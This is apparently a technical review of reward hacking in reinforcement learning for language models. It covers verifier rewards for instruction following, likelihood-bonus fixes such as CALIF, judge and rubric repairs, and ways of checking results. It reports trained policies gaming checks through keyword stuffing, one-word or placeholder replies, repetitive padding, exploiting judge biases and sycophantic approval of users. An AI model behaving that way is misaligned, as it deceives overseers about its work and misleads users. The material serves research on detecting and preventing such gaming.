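Developers first used word and format checks to test models. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has about 540 prompts and 25 types of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). The constraints cover length, capital letters, keywords and formats such as JSON.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training Llama models, used the checks as rewards. The researchers made 14,973 prompts by adding IFEval's types of constraint to existing instructions, then mixed these with about as many maths problems. A reply earned 10 if the verifier accepted it and 0 otherwise. They trained with PPO and a KL penalty, and called the approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

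IFEval scores rose only slightly, from 81.1% to 82.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 82.6% to 83.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Some runs with the smaller model reached 84.8%, but those versions tended to do worse on other tests. The researchers therefore evaluated the model regularly during training and kept an earlier version.

They also reported over-optimisation. When they lowered β, the policy moved further from its starting point and its average score across all tests usually fell. But the runs they plotted used maths problems. For word and format checks, their only evidence of over-optimisation is sample replies.

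### New constraints in IFBench

A model trained on IFEval's 25 types of constraint may have learned to follow only those. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test this, with 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, but leading ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

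The researchers wrote 29 more constraint types for training and combined them with IFEval's. They trained with GRPO, using a weighted sum of the rewards for the individual constraints. Their main starting point was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before its reinforcement learning. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 92.2%, and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%. None of IFBench's constraint types appeared in training, so the second gain shows that the model had learned more than how to satisfy the types it was trained on.

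The model's maths score barely changed, but its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. In that test, a language model compares replies to ordinary requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

In one extreme sample output, the task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The reply had to contain at least 972 words, at least five uses of "interview", six highlighted passages and the keywords "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The printed part of the reply just repeats those five words in bold, with no calculation. A topic-word count encourages the same keyword stuffing. Combining constraints at random strengthens the incentive, since "shoulder" has no natural place in an answer about flower prices.

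Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate how well replies answered the request alone, showing it the prompt without the constraints. On both benchmarks, it rated the model's replies higher before training than after. A lower rating does not prove reward gaming, because some constraints make a good answer harder to write, as in the paper's example of a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word.

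### Frontier models that pass without answering

Yoon and colleagues measured how well current frontier models follow constraints and how well they answer the request. They used verifiers to check whether each reply met its IFBench constraints. To score the reply as an answer to the request, they averaged ratings from 1 to 10 given by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation in response to one request and received a rating of 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00. The model could have met the constraint and still given its full explanation by including five numbers in it.

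All the models in this comparison answered well without constraints. When constraints were added, the models that met the most of them tended to lose the most quality. A ranking based only on constraints can therefore favour models that answer the request poorly. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, assesses instruction following using only IFBench's constraint scores.

Differences between companies' models could have many causes, so this comparison can't show that training on verifiers is responsible. The OLMo 3 models allow a closer comparison because their developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. However, OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, which may have contributed to the decline.

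### Training on the checks alone

For a controlled test, Yoon and colleagues trained models on prompts with one to five constraints, using only the verifiers as the reward. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without a reasoning phase before the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that Pyatkin and colleagues used. The KL coefficient was only 0.001.

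On average across the five settings, compliance on IFBench (the share of prompts for which the reply met every constraint) rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a drop in every setting. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge of answer quality, and language-model judges have biases.

Before training, the models were weakest at following constraints on individual words. These constraints produced both the largest gain in compliance and the largest loss of quality. The replies also became much shorter. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model explained the function in three sentences, met the constraint and received a rating of 7. After training, it replied only "config", which also met the constraint but received a rating of 1.

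Prompts where the reply passed the checks both before and after training help separate gaming from quality loss that a constraint makes unavoidable. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points on average. The constraints can't explain this drop, because the untrained models had already met them with better replies. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts where the reply passed only after training, and part of that larger drop may be unavoidable.

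Shorter replies are not always worse. *SciIF* (2026) reports that similar training improved an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's IFEval scores, mainly on length limits, forbidden words and punctuation bans. It attributes these gains to the model dropping conversational extras, and says that the shorter replies still did what the user asked. If a user sets a strict length limit, leaving out a friendly introduction is an improvement. But a verifier gives the same reward whether the model cuts the introduction or the answer.

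### The factor that a verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what is missing from the reward. A good reply should be probable given both the request x and the constraints c:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The first factor on the right is the probability that reply y meets the constraints, which the verifiers measure. The second is the probability of the reply given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it does not affect which reply is best. A reward based only on verifiers omits the second factor. "Config" meets the word constraint but is a very unlikely answer to a request to explain a function.

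The KL penalty partly offsets this by discouraging replies to which the reference model assigns low probability. But the reference model calculates that probability from the full prompt, including the constraints, and at a coefficient of 0.001 the penalty was too weak to prevent the decline.

To estimate the missing factor, the researchers gave the frozen reference model the request without the constraints and calculated the average log-probability of the reply's tokens:

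ℓ(y) = (1/T) × Σ log ρ(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

Here T is the number of tokens in the reply and ρ is the reference model. When the smallest Qwen3 model was trained without reasoning on verifiers alone, the average ℓ fell from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the geometric mean token probability fell from 0.22 to 0.003.

### Rewarding likelihood directly

The obvious fix is to add the likelihood to the reward. Yoon and colleagues gave replies that met at least one constraint a bonus of 0.1 × exp(ℓ), which can't exceed 0.1. They tried this only on the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning. Average ℓ rose to −0.68, but quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, slightly lower than with no bonus. The average reply grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and only 17.7% of its two-token sequences were distinct, compared with 71.3% before training.

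Repetition raises ℓ because a language model assigns high probability to repeated phrases. Suppose a normal answer has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.5. If the policy adds 400 tokens of a repeated phrase, each with a log-probability of −0.1, the average for the whole reply rises to −0.38. The bonus roughly triples, from 0.022 to 0.068, although the extra text adds no useful information.

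### A bonus between two limits

Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), gives a bonus for a likelihood within a normal range instead of for the highest possible one. Before training, the reference model writes two replies for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The program calculates ℓ for both replies using the request alone. The first value, ℓ₀, is the lower limit, and the second, ℓ₁, is the upper limit. During training, the reward depends on where the policy's new reply falls:

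- Below ℓ₀, it earns the verifier reward and no bonus.
- Between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, it earns the verifier reward plus α, provided that it meets at least one constraint.
- Above ℓ₁, it earns 0, even if it meets every constraint.

If ℓ₀ happens to be higher than ℓ₁, no reply gets the bonus, and those above ℓ₁ still earn 0.

Suppose a prompt has two constraints, the limits are −1.5 and −0.8, and α is 0.1, the value in the main experiments.

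| Reply | Constraints met | ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few keywords | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1.0 |
| A full answer | 2 of 2 | −1.1 | 1.1 |
| A full answer that misses one constraint | 1 of 2 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| A phrase repeated many times | 2 of 2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The keywords still score higher than the full answer that misses a constraint. With at most five constraints, each one is worth at least 0.2, so a bonus of 0.1 never outweighs meeting another constraint. The bonus mainly affects the ranking of replies that meet the same number of constraints.

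When every reply in a group meets the same number of constraints, GRPO's rescaling lets even a tiny bonus influence training. This probably helps explain why the method preserved quality at every α tested, from 0.001 to 1.

The table shows the results for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning.

| Training | Compliance | Quality | Average ℓ | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
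| Verifiers only, β = 0.001 | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifiers only, β = 0.05 | 23.00 | 3.98 | not reported | not reported |
| Direct likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Bonus between two limits | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| Same, without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| Same, without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

Both limits are necessary. Without the lower one, even a handful of keywords gets the bonus, and the result is close to training on verifiers alone. Removing the upper one makes replies longer and more predictable and lowers their quality. The exact position of the limits matters less, since quality stayed at about 4.0 when the researchers estimated them from eight replies each and made the range slightly narrower or wider.

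Across all five settings, CALIF raised average compliance from 26.98 to 34.64, while quality stayed about the same, at 4.59. The compliance gain was about 43% of the gain from training on verifiers alone. In 1,500 pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF's replies beat those from verifier-only training 1,065 times, lost 222 times and tied 213 times.

The improvement extended to three other benchmarks, which include requirements that a simple program can't check, such as meaning and usefulness. CALIF beat the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on verifiers alone beat them in only 14.

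On prompts where the reply passed only after training, quality fell by 0.28 points with CALIF and by 2.05 points with training on verifiers alone. These figures aren't directly comparable, because CALIF made fewer replies pass, and those may have been the ones whose constraints were easiest to combine with a good answer.

CALIF depends on the reference model already answering the bare request well. It does not check facts, so a fluent wrong answer can fall between the limits and earn the bonus. Likelihood is still a proxy, and the upper limit only stops the policy from raising it too far.

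### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

A developer could protect quality by increasing the KL coefficient, but this reduced compliance when Yoon and colleagues tried seven values from 0 to 0.05 in verifier-only training of the smallest Qwen3 model. At 0.05, quality was 3.98, the same as before training, but compliance had risen only from 22.22 to 23.00.

The likely reason is that the reference model usually fails these prompts, and a strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to everything the reference model does, including those failures. CALIF only requires the reply's average likelihood to stay within a range, so the policy has more freedom to change the wording. CALIF still preserved most of the quality when the researchers removed the KL penalty.

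These values of β can't be compared directly with those in the earlier formula for the optimum, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. The test is good evidence that tuning β was not enough for the one small model it covered, but a larger model that already meets more of the constraints might lose less compliance under a strong penalty.

### Repairs that use a second model

Other researchers have added a model to evaluate the reply. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model trained on human-style preferences. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check whether the reply fulfilled the purpose of the instruction. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used program checks for some constraints and a language model for the rest.

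| Repair | Measure | Before training | Trained without it | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference reward | IFBench (%) | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30 |
| Preference reward | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| CALIF | IFBench (%) | 27.0 | 44.9 | 34.6 |
| CALIF | Quality, 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Intent check | Share of trap instructions gamed (%) | not given | 14.5 | 7.6 |
| Program and model checks | IFEval (%) | 68.4 | 74.7 | 84.5 |
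| Program and model checks | AlpacaEval 2 | 7.9 | not given | 22.0 |

The studies used different models and training data, so the rows do not rank the repairs.

Pyatkin and colleagues used a preference reward model to adjust the reward for any reply that the verifiers had rewarded. They added 1 if the model scored the reply above 7, roughly the model's average, and subtracted 0.5 otherwise. This restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score but kept only about a quarter of the gain on IFBench. If each constraint adds 1 to the reward, meeting two more constraints adds more than the 1.5 difference between a high and a low preference score, so stuffing could still increase the reward on prompts with long lists of constraints.

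*Tulu 3* advises against adding a reward model's scores to the verifier reward, because doing so gave noisier results. That test used maths problems, where the verifier already checks whether the answer is right. A second signal has more to contribute when the verifier checks only keywords or length.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with a similar bonus based on ratings from a language-model judge. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained Tülu 3 model scored 5.43 on quality and 26.89 on compliance, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 with CALIF. The judge-based reward had an advantage in quality because it used the same rating instructions as the final evaluation. It also requires the judge to generate a rating for every training reply, while CALIF needs at most one extra pass through the reference model.

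Guo and colleagues give the example of an instruction to write a blog title inside double angle brackets. A model can pass the format check by putting the word "title" between the brackets. In their method, a reply gets a reward of 1 only if it passes every program check, every language-model check and the intent check. The placeholder fails the intent check, so it gets 0.

The researchers measured gaming separately, using trap instructions that invite known shortcuts. Programs searched the replies for copied placeholders, empty list entries, pointless repetition and copied section markers. The results were not part of the reward, so the policy had no incentive to avoid these patterns. The intent check reduced the share of trap instructions whose replies contained at least one shortcut from 14.53% to 7.60%. When the reward came from program checks alone, the share peaked at 65.74%. These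 rates cover only the shortcuts the researchers looked for, and the programs might miss a one-word answer such as "config".

A version without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, while the best complete system scored 87.43%. Judged by this benchmark alone, removing the safeguard would look like an improvement. The complete method still raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 72.64% to 83.73%, with almost no change in its average score on 12 general tests.

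Guo and colleagues conclude that a KL penalty can't effectively prevent gaming, but they report only one coefficient, 0.005, which is a tenth of the value at which Yoon and colleagues recovered the original quality. Yoon and colleagues report a wider range of values, so their results are better evidence. They show that a strong penalty can protect quality but removes nearly all the gain in compliance.

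Peng and colleagues used programs to check length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, to check style and content. Each set of checks gives 1 if the reply meets all of its constraints and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two. A reply stuffed with keywords can therefore earn 0.5 by passing only the program checks, whereas Guo and colleagues' rule would give it 0.

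Training an earlier version of Tülu 3 with checks by both programs and a language model raised its IFEval score from 68.4% to 84.5%. With program checks alone, the score was 74.7%, but about 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned style or content, so removing the language model also removed most of the reward signal. When the language model checked everything, including length and keywords, which programs are better at counting, the score was 81.7%.

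AlpacaEval scores rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas they fell in Pyatkin and colleagues' study. However, their model started with a much higher score because it had already been trained on preferred and rejected replies. A second model in Peng and colleagues' study fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

The language model used as a checker, QwQ-32B, occupied eight GPUs during training and took about 80% of the time for each step. A specially trained checker with 7 billion parameters needed only one GPU, but the policy then scored 80.0% on IFEval instead of 84.5%.

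*Instructions are all you need* (2025) trains a classifier, instead of using a large judge, to check constraints that a program can't. For each constraint, it treats a reply to the prompt with that constraint as a positive example and a reply to the prompt without it as a negative one. This requires no human annotation, but some labels are wrong because a model may write formally without being asked. The reward for such a constraint is the classifier's probability that the reply meets it. The emotion rewards also use a classifier's probability, so a policy could game this reward in the same ways.

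## Checking the result with measures the reward did not use

Training on a score nearly always raises that score, so a high reward at the end of a run is weak evidence that the text improved. Researchers need to check the text with other measures, though each of these also misses some problems.

### Why grading with the training score is circular

An automatic score is roughly a sum, as Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it:

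score = true quality + bias + noise

Training raises a reward score that combines the quality of the text with the scorer's bias. If researchers then grade the policy with the same scorer, they can't tell whether quality or bias raised the score. A different scorer helps only to the extent that its bias differs from the first scorer's.

The three weekend replies in the earlier example show the effect. The training classifier gives a joy probability of 0.05 to "Not much happened", 0.60 to "We had a lovely picnic" and 0.95 to "Yay yay yay!" Suppose that a second classifier, trained on other data, gives them 0.05, 0.70 and 0.40 respectively, and that 5%, 80% and 10% of readers call them joyful. The averages below weight these numbers by how often the best policy gives each reply.

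| Penalty | KL divergence (nats) | Training classifier | Second classifier | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| β = 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| β = 0.1 | 3.54 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| No penalty | 4.61 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Down to β = 0.5 the three columns agree, so any one of them would be enough. Below that, the training score keeps rising, while the readers' ratings peak at β = 0.2 and then fall sharply. The second classifier's average starts to fall one row later than the readers' ratings, because this classifier also overrates "Yay yay yay!", though less than the training classifier does. If it had given that string 0.90, its average would have risen in every row and appeared to confirm the training score.

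### A second classifier

In a 2022 experiment that Lambert describes, Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to score well on one model and tested it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer raised the score on the second. Because both halves came from the same dataset, both models would share any misjudgment common to its raters, and the true quality of the policy's outputs may have stopped improving earlier.

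*Attribute Alignment* (2021), a study of steering GPT-2, used one sentiment classifier trained on IMDB film reviews and another trained on SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The two gave similar predictions on the generated texts, but both were trained on film reviews, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

A second classifier's result is more convincing when a different kind of evidence supports it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered models by changing their internal activations, then scored the texts with an outside emotion classifier. The classifier found the expected shift in 37 of 40 pairs of scenarios. In GPT-2, increasing the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041 and raised that of joy from 0.001 to 0.527. Measurements inside the model and a manual reading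 of the texts showed the change at the same strength. Nobody had optimised the text against this classifier, so the shift was unlikely to have exploited its errors.

### Human ratings

People can judge a reply without the classifier or the word list, but their judgments depend on what they see and what the researchers ask. Raters can't tell whether a reply fits the user's message if they never see that message, and they will miss a collapse like the wedding parties if they read one text at a time. Emotion, fluency and fit also need separate questions, because a furious but incoherent reply should score high on anger and low on fluency. *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024) told its raters to ignore the wanted qualities when judging fluency, and to ignore fluency when judging those qualities.

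Raters often disagree. In that study their agreement was 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. *CTRLEval* (2022), which tests automatic measures of steered text, reports 0.626 for sentiment and 0.622 for topic on a similar scale. It averaged five ratings per text, which gives a steadier result than a single rating.

### How well automatic scores match people

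When *CTRLEval* appeared, no standard test set existed for comparing automatic scores of steered text with human ratings, and the published comparisons are mixed.

The most discouraging comparison with human ratings comes from *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018), which rewrote sentences to change their sentiment or style and compared a classifier's ratings of each system with people's ratings. The two sometimes agreed well, but on Amazon reviews they did not correlate at all. Later results are better. In the 2024 study, human ratings were generally consistent with the automatic ones. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five raters each compared 200 pairs of emotional texts and broadly agreed with GPT-4o, although their judgments showed smaller differences between steering methods than GPT-4o's did. The raters were the paper's own authors, which makes this a fairly weak check.

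*The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026) reports over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. Moderate steering made the intended emotions stronger while the text stayed comprehensible. The effect was largest for disgust and very small for surprise. Human and automatic ratings had an average correlation of 0.776, but this was for text quality, not emotion. The correlation also varied between 0.157 and 0.985, and the automatic ratings came from the same model that had written the text. The emotion classifier had a reported accuracy of 66%.

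The closest agreement comes from *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbots trained to be empathetic. Two people labelled 150 replies for whether each reply told the user that he or she was not in the wrong. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.82, and two language-model judges agreed with one of them at 0.82 and 0.79. The check is more useful because the sample included replies from trained policies as well as from the original models. But the question was narrow and well defined, and a judge that answers it well may still be poor at rating how joyful a reply is.

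### Low perplexity and repetition

Diversity measures detect a policy that produces the same fluent sentence every time, as one of Khalifa and colleagues' policies nearly did, but they don't detect varied gibberish. Perplexity does, but a low value can also be a sign of repetition, because repeated phrases are easy to predict.

In the earlier example, padding the answer with a repeated phrase raised its average log-probability from −1.5 to −0.38. This lowers its perplexity from about 4.5 to 1.5, so the padded answer scores as far more fluent than the original.

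In *Controllable Emotion Generation with Emotion Vectors*, Dong, Jin and colleagues (2025) steered 11 models by adding vectors to their activations, and treated lower perplexity as better fluency. When they doubled the vector, Gemma's perplexity fell from 20.19 to 1.60, while the share of its answers that were on topic fell from 61% to 46%. Ordinary prose is never that predictable, so repetition is the likely cause. They did notice the problem in Llama 2, which they called a "repeater" because it repeated itself so much at four times the normal strength.

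### Reward against KL divergence

A plot of reward against KL divergence shows how far the policy had to move for each gain. Adding the second classifier's scores and the readers' judgments to the same plot would show where they stop agreeing with the training score, which in the weekend example happens between 0.12 and 3.54 nats. According to Lambert, training with PPO usually moves a model much further than best-of-n sampling does, so comparisons between methods need care. The size of the divergence also doesn't show whether the text got better or worse.

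### Rewards from simulated users

A classifier reads one reply and a word list reads even less, so an obvious improvement is a scorer that follows the whole conversation. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to play users with a problem. Each simulated user has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. A conversation runs as follows:

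1. The simulated user describes the problem.
2. The policy replies.
3. The simulator reasons about how the user would feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message.
4. The exchange continues for up to ten turns, or until the score drops to zero.
5. The final score divided by 100 is the reward.

The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Its score on a benchmark of emotional conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2 in the best version, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. Its maths score hardly changed, and its everyday chat score rose from 37.8 to 62.1.

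These results are partly circular, because DeepSeek-V3 also played the users in the evaluation by default. With a simulated user who was more reserved and accepted less advice, the same model scored 59.6. "Verifiable" in the method's full name means that the score follows from recorded reasoning steps, not that anyone checked the simulated user's feelings against a real person's in each conversation.

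Wang, Ma and colleagues argue that their reward is hard to game. They say the scores did not rise simply because replies got longer, and that a wide range of users keeps the policy from exploiting one set of preferences. But versions of the model that did not reason before replying tended to settle on stock phrases such as "I'm here for you".

### Users who wanted to hear that they were right

The range of users was itself a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that 24.6% of RLVER's simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. They retrained the same Qwen model with this share set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%, using a different model to simulate the users. They then tested it on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was at fault in a dispute. Readers had blamed the writer in half of the posts.

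The original model told 34% of the blamed writers that they were not in the wrong. This figure rose by 3 to 4 points for every 10-point increase in the share of approval-seeking users, and stayed at 34% to 36% without such users. The policy also approved more often of writers whom the community had not blamed, so it could still tell the two groups apart but had become more lenient toward both.

Asking for honesty barely helped. The rise was 11 points for blamed writers who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and 13 points for those who didn't. When the policy's training included information about what each user wanted, it mostly approved of the users who wanted approval, whether or not they were at fault.

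Policies trained without approval-seeking users stayed within 3 points of the original model at every KL divergence measured, so distance from the original did not explain the change. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the emotion score with a rating from a language model that was not shown what the user wanted. The effect shrank only from 17.4 to 13.1 points, probably because the conversations it rated included the users' pleased reactions.

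Standard tests did not reveal these problems. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the trained models scored between 48 and 58 with no clear pattern, and the original scored 50.3. Five of six usable empathetic models released by other groups were also more approving than their base models of writers who had been blamed, even when the writers asked for honesty. Those models differ from their base models in several ways, so the cause is unclear.

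### Rubrics and language-model judges

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. A language model judges which criteria the reply meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. If a medical rubric gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for advising a doctor's visit and 2 for mentioning side effects, a reply that names the cause and mentions side effects but doesn't advise a visit earns 0.7. Some rubrics also list faults, and a reply earns those points by avoiding them.

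In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and checked the training judge against a panel of three stronger models. They looked at criteria on which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured how much of that credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Rejected credit, medicine | Rejected credit, science |
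|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A better judge therefore removed most of this kind of gaming but did not make the answers better overall. When the three models on the panel used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

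The rubrics are a likely reason, because about 90% of their weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Such a rubric works much like a topic-word count, but with sentences instead of words, because adding material raises the score and padding barely lowers it. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives two cases in which a poor answer earned full reward under a rubric written by a language model.

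Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known faults in a judge to observe how a policy would exploit them. The judge added 0.5 to the score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as specific words or self-praise. In six of eight runs, the policy exploited the fault, and the reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. In instruction training, the word bonus dominated from about step 116 and the self-praise bonus from about step 478. Early in training, good replies were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain a rewarded word, so training on the task itself may have helped spread these words.

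| Training | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Judge without a planted fault | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |

IFBench, which checks replies with programs, detected the damage, but Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares pairs of replies, ranked the self-praising model highest. A judge model can be a poor check on a policy trained with another judge if both favor the same features in a reply.

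### Repetition and stray tokens in stories

No program can check the quality of creative writing, so developers depend on judges. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its original version stopped improving consistently. A score for repeated word sequences rose from 11.51 to 13.58. Some stories from models trained on the judgments of models of the same kind also contained stray non-English tokens, which interrupt the first sentence of the story in the printed example.

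In their alternative, a frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins within its group. The average reward in a group is always one half, so the policy can't raise it by making every story more appealing to the judge. Training also starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, with half the weight on the newest. They chose this interval after training on single criteria for 200 steps. The score on the trained criterion kept improving throughout, while overall story quality peaked near step 100 and then declined.

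With this method the repetition score fell to 7.52, below the original model's. GPT-5.2 preferred the new stories to the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, against 57.5% for stories from the fixed-rubric model. Three professional annotators, who compared 500 pairs each, preferred the new stories 70.5% of the time. The human test is good evidence of a real improvement, but it did not include the fixed-rubric model, so the comparison between the two methods depends on automatic judges, which did not always agree. On another benchmark, the rubric score for the new stories rose from 45.4 to 50.1 with GPT-5.2 as the judge but fell from 40.8 to 40.0 with Claude 4.5 Opus.

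### Combining several scorers

Developers can also put several scorers into the reward. *Echo-N1* (2025), which trains a companion chatbot, adds a score for empathy to a score for sounding human. Lambert lists using a group of reward models as one remedy for over-optimisation.

The result depends on how the scores are combined. In the weekend example, averaging the two classifiers' scores gives "Yay yay yay!" 0.675 and the picnic reply 0.65, so the string still ranks first. Taking the lower of the two scores gives 0.40 and 0.60, which puts the picnic reply first. But combining scores can't remove an error that both classifiers make. If the second classifier had also given the string 0.90, no way of combining them would have put the picnic reply first.

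Language-model judges share many weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five high-quality reward models and found persistent biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence, as well as biases related to certain models' styles and the order of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly marked a criterion as met, grouping them by type of error. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Both gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only discussed a related subject.

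Another approach, used in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and score all replies to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria. Removing 30% to 50% worked best, as judged by a stronger model not used in training. Motwani and colleagues tried a similar method on stories. It raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7% on one benchmark but lowered it from 61.1% to 55.4% on another.

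A developer who puts every available judge into the reward has only people left for testing.

### Reading one set of results

Dong and colleagues' results show three quite different patterns. They used a classifier to identify emotional replies, and GPT-4o-mini to rate how intense the emotions were and judge whether the reply touched on the user's question. They averaged the vectors over five emotions, so they were aiming for emotional text in general.

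| Model | Vector strength | Classed as emotional (%) | Intensity | On topic (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM | none | 52.8 | 0.40 | 96.3 | 6.97 |
| MiniCPM | double | 99.5 | 1.22 | 86.0 | 8.27 |
| Llama 3.1 | none | 33.0 | 0.23 | 93.0 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | double | 100.0 | 1.65 | 32.0 | 2.51 |
| Qwen2.5 | none | 57.3 | 0.28 | 99.3 | 5.19 |
| Qwen2.5 | normal | 50.0 | 0.86 | 97.5 | 5.41 |

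The steering of MiniCPM appears to be real. Emotion scores rose on two different scorers, most replies stayed on topic, and perplexity rose only a little, so there is no sign of a loop. Without a measure of diversity, though, we can't rule out that the model opens every reply with the same exclamation.

Llama 3.1 scored best on emotion, but two thirds of its replies no longer related to the question, and its text became more predictable. Dong and colleagues did not train on any score, so here the pattern means the vector was too strong. In a policy trained on the classifier, the same pattern would suggest gaming of the classifier.

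The Qwen2.5 results don't settle the question. The replies stayed on topic and were about as predictable as before, but the classifier labeled fewer of them emotional while GPT-4o-mini's intensity rating tripled. The vector may have added a mild warmth that the classifier misses, or GPT-4o-mini may rate replies as emotional when a human reader would not. Ratings from people who read each question with its reply could show which explanation is right, but the study has none.
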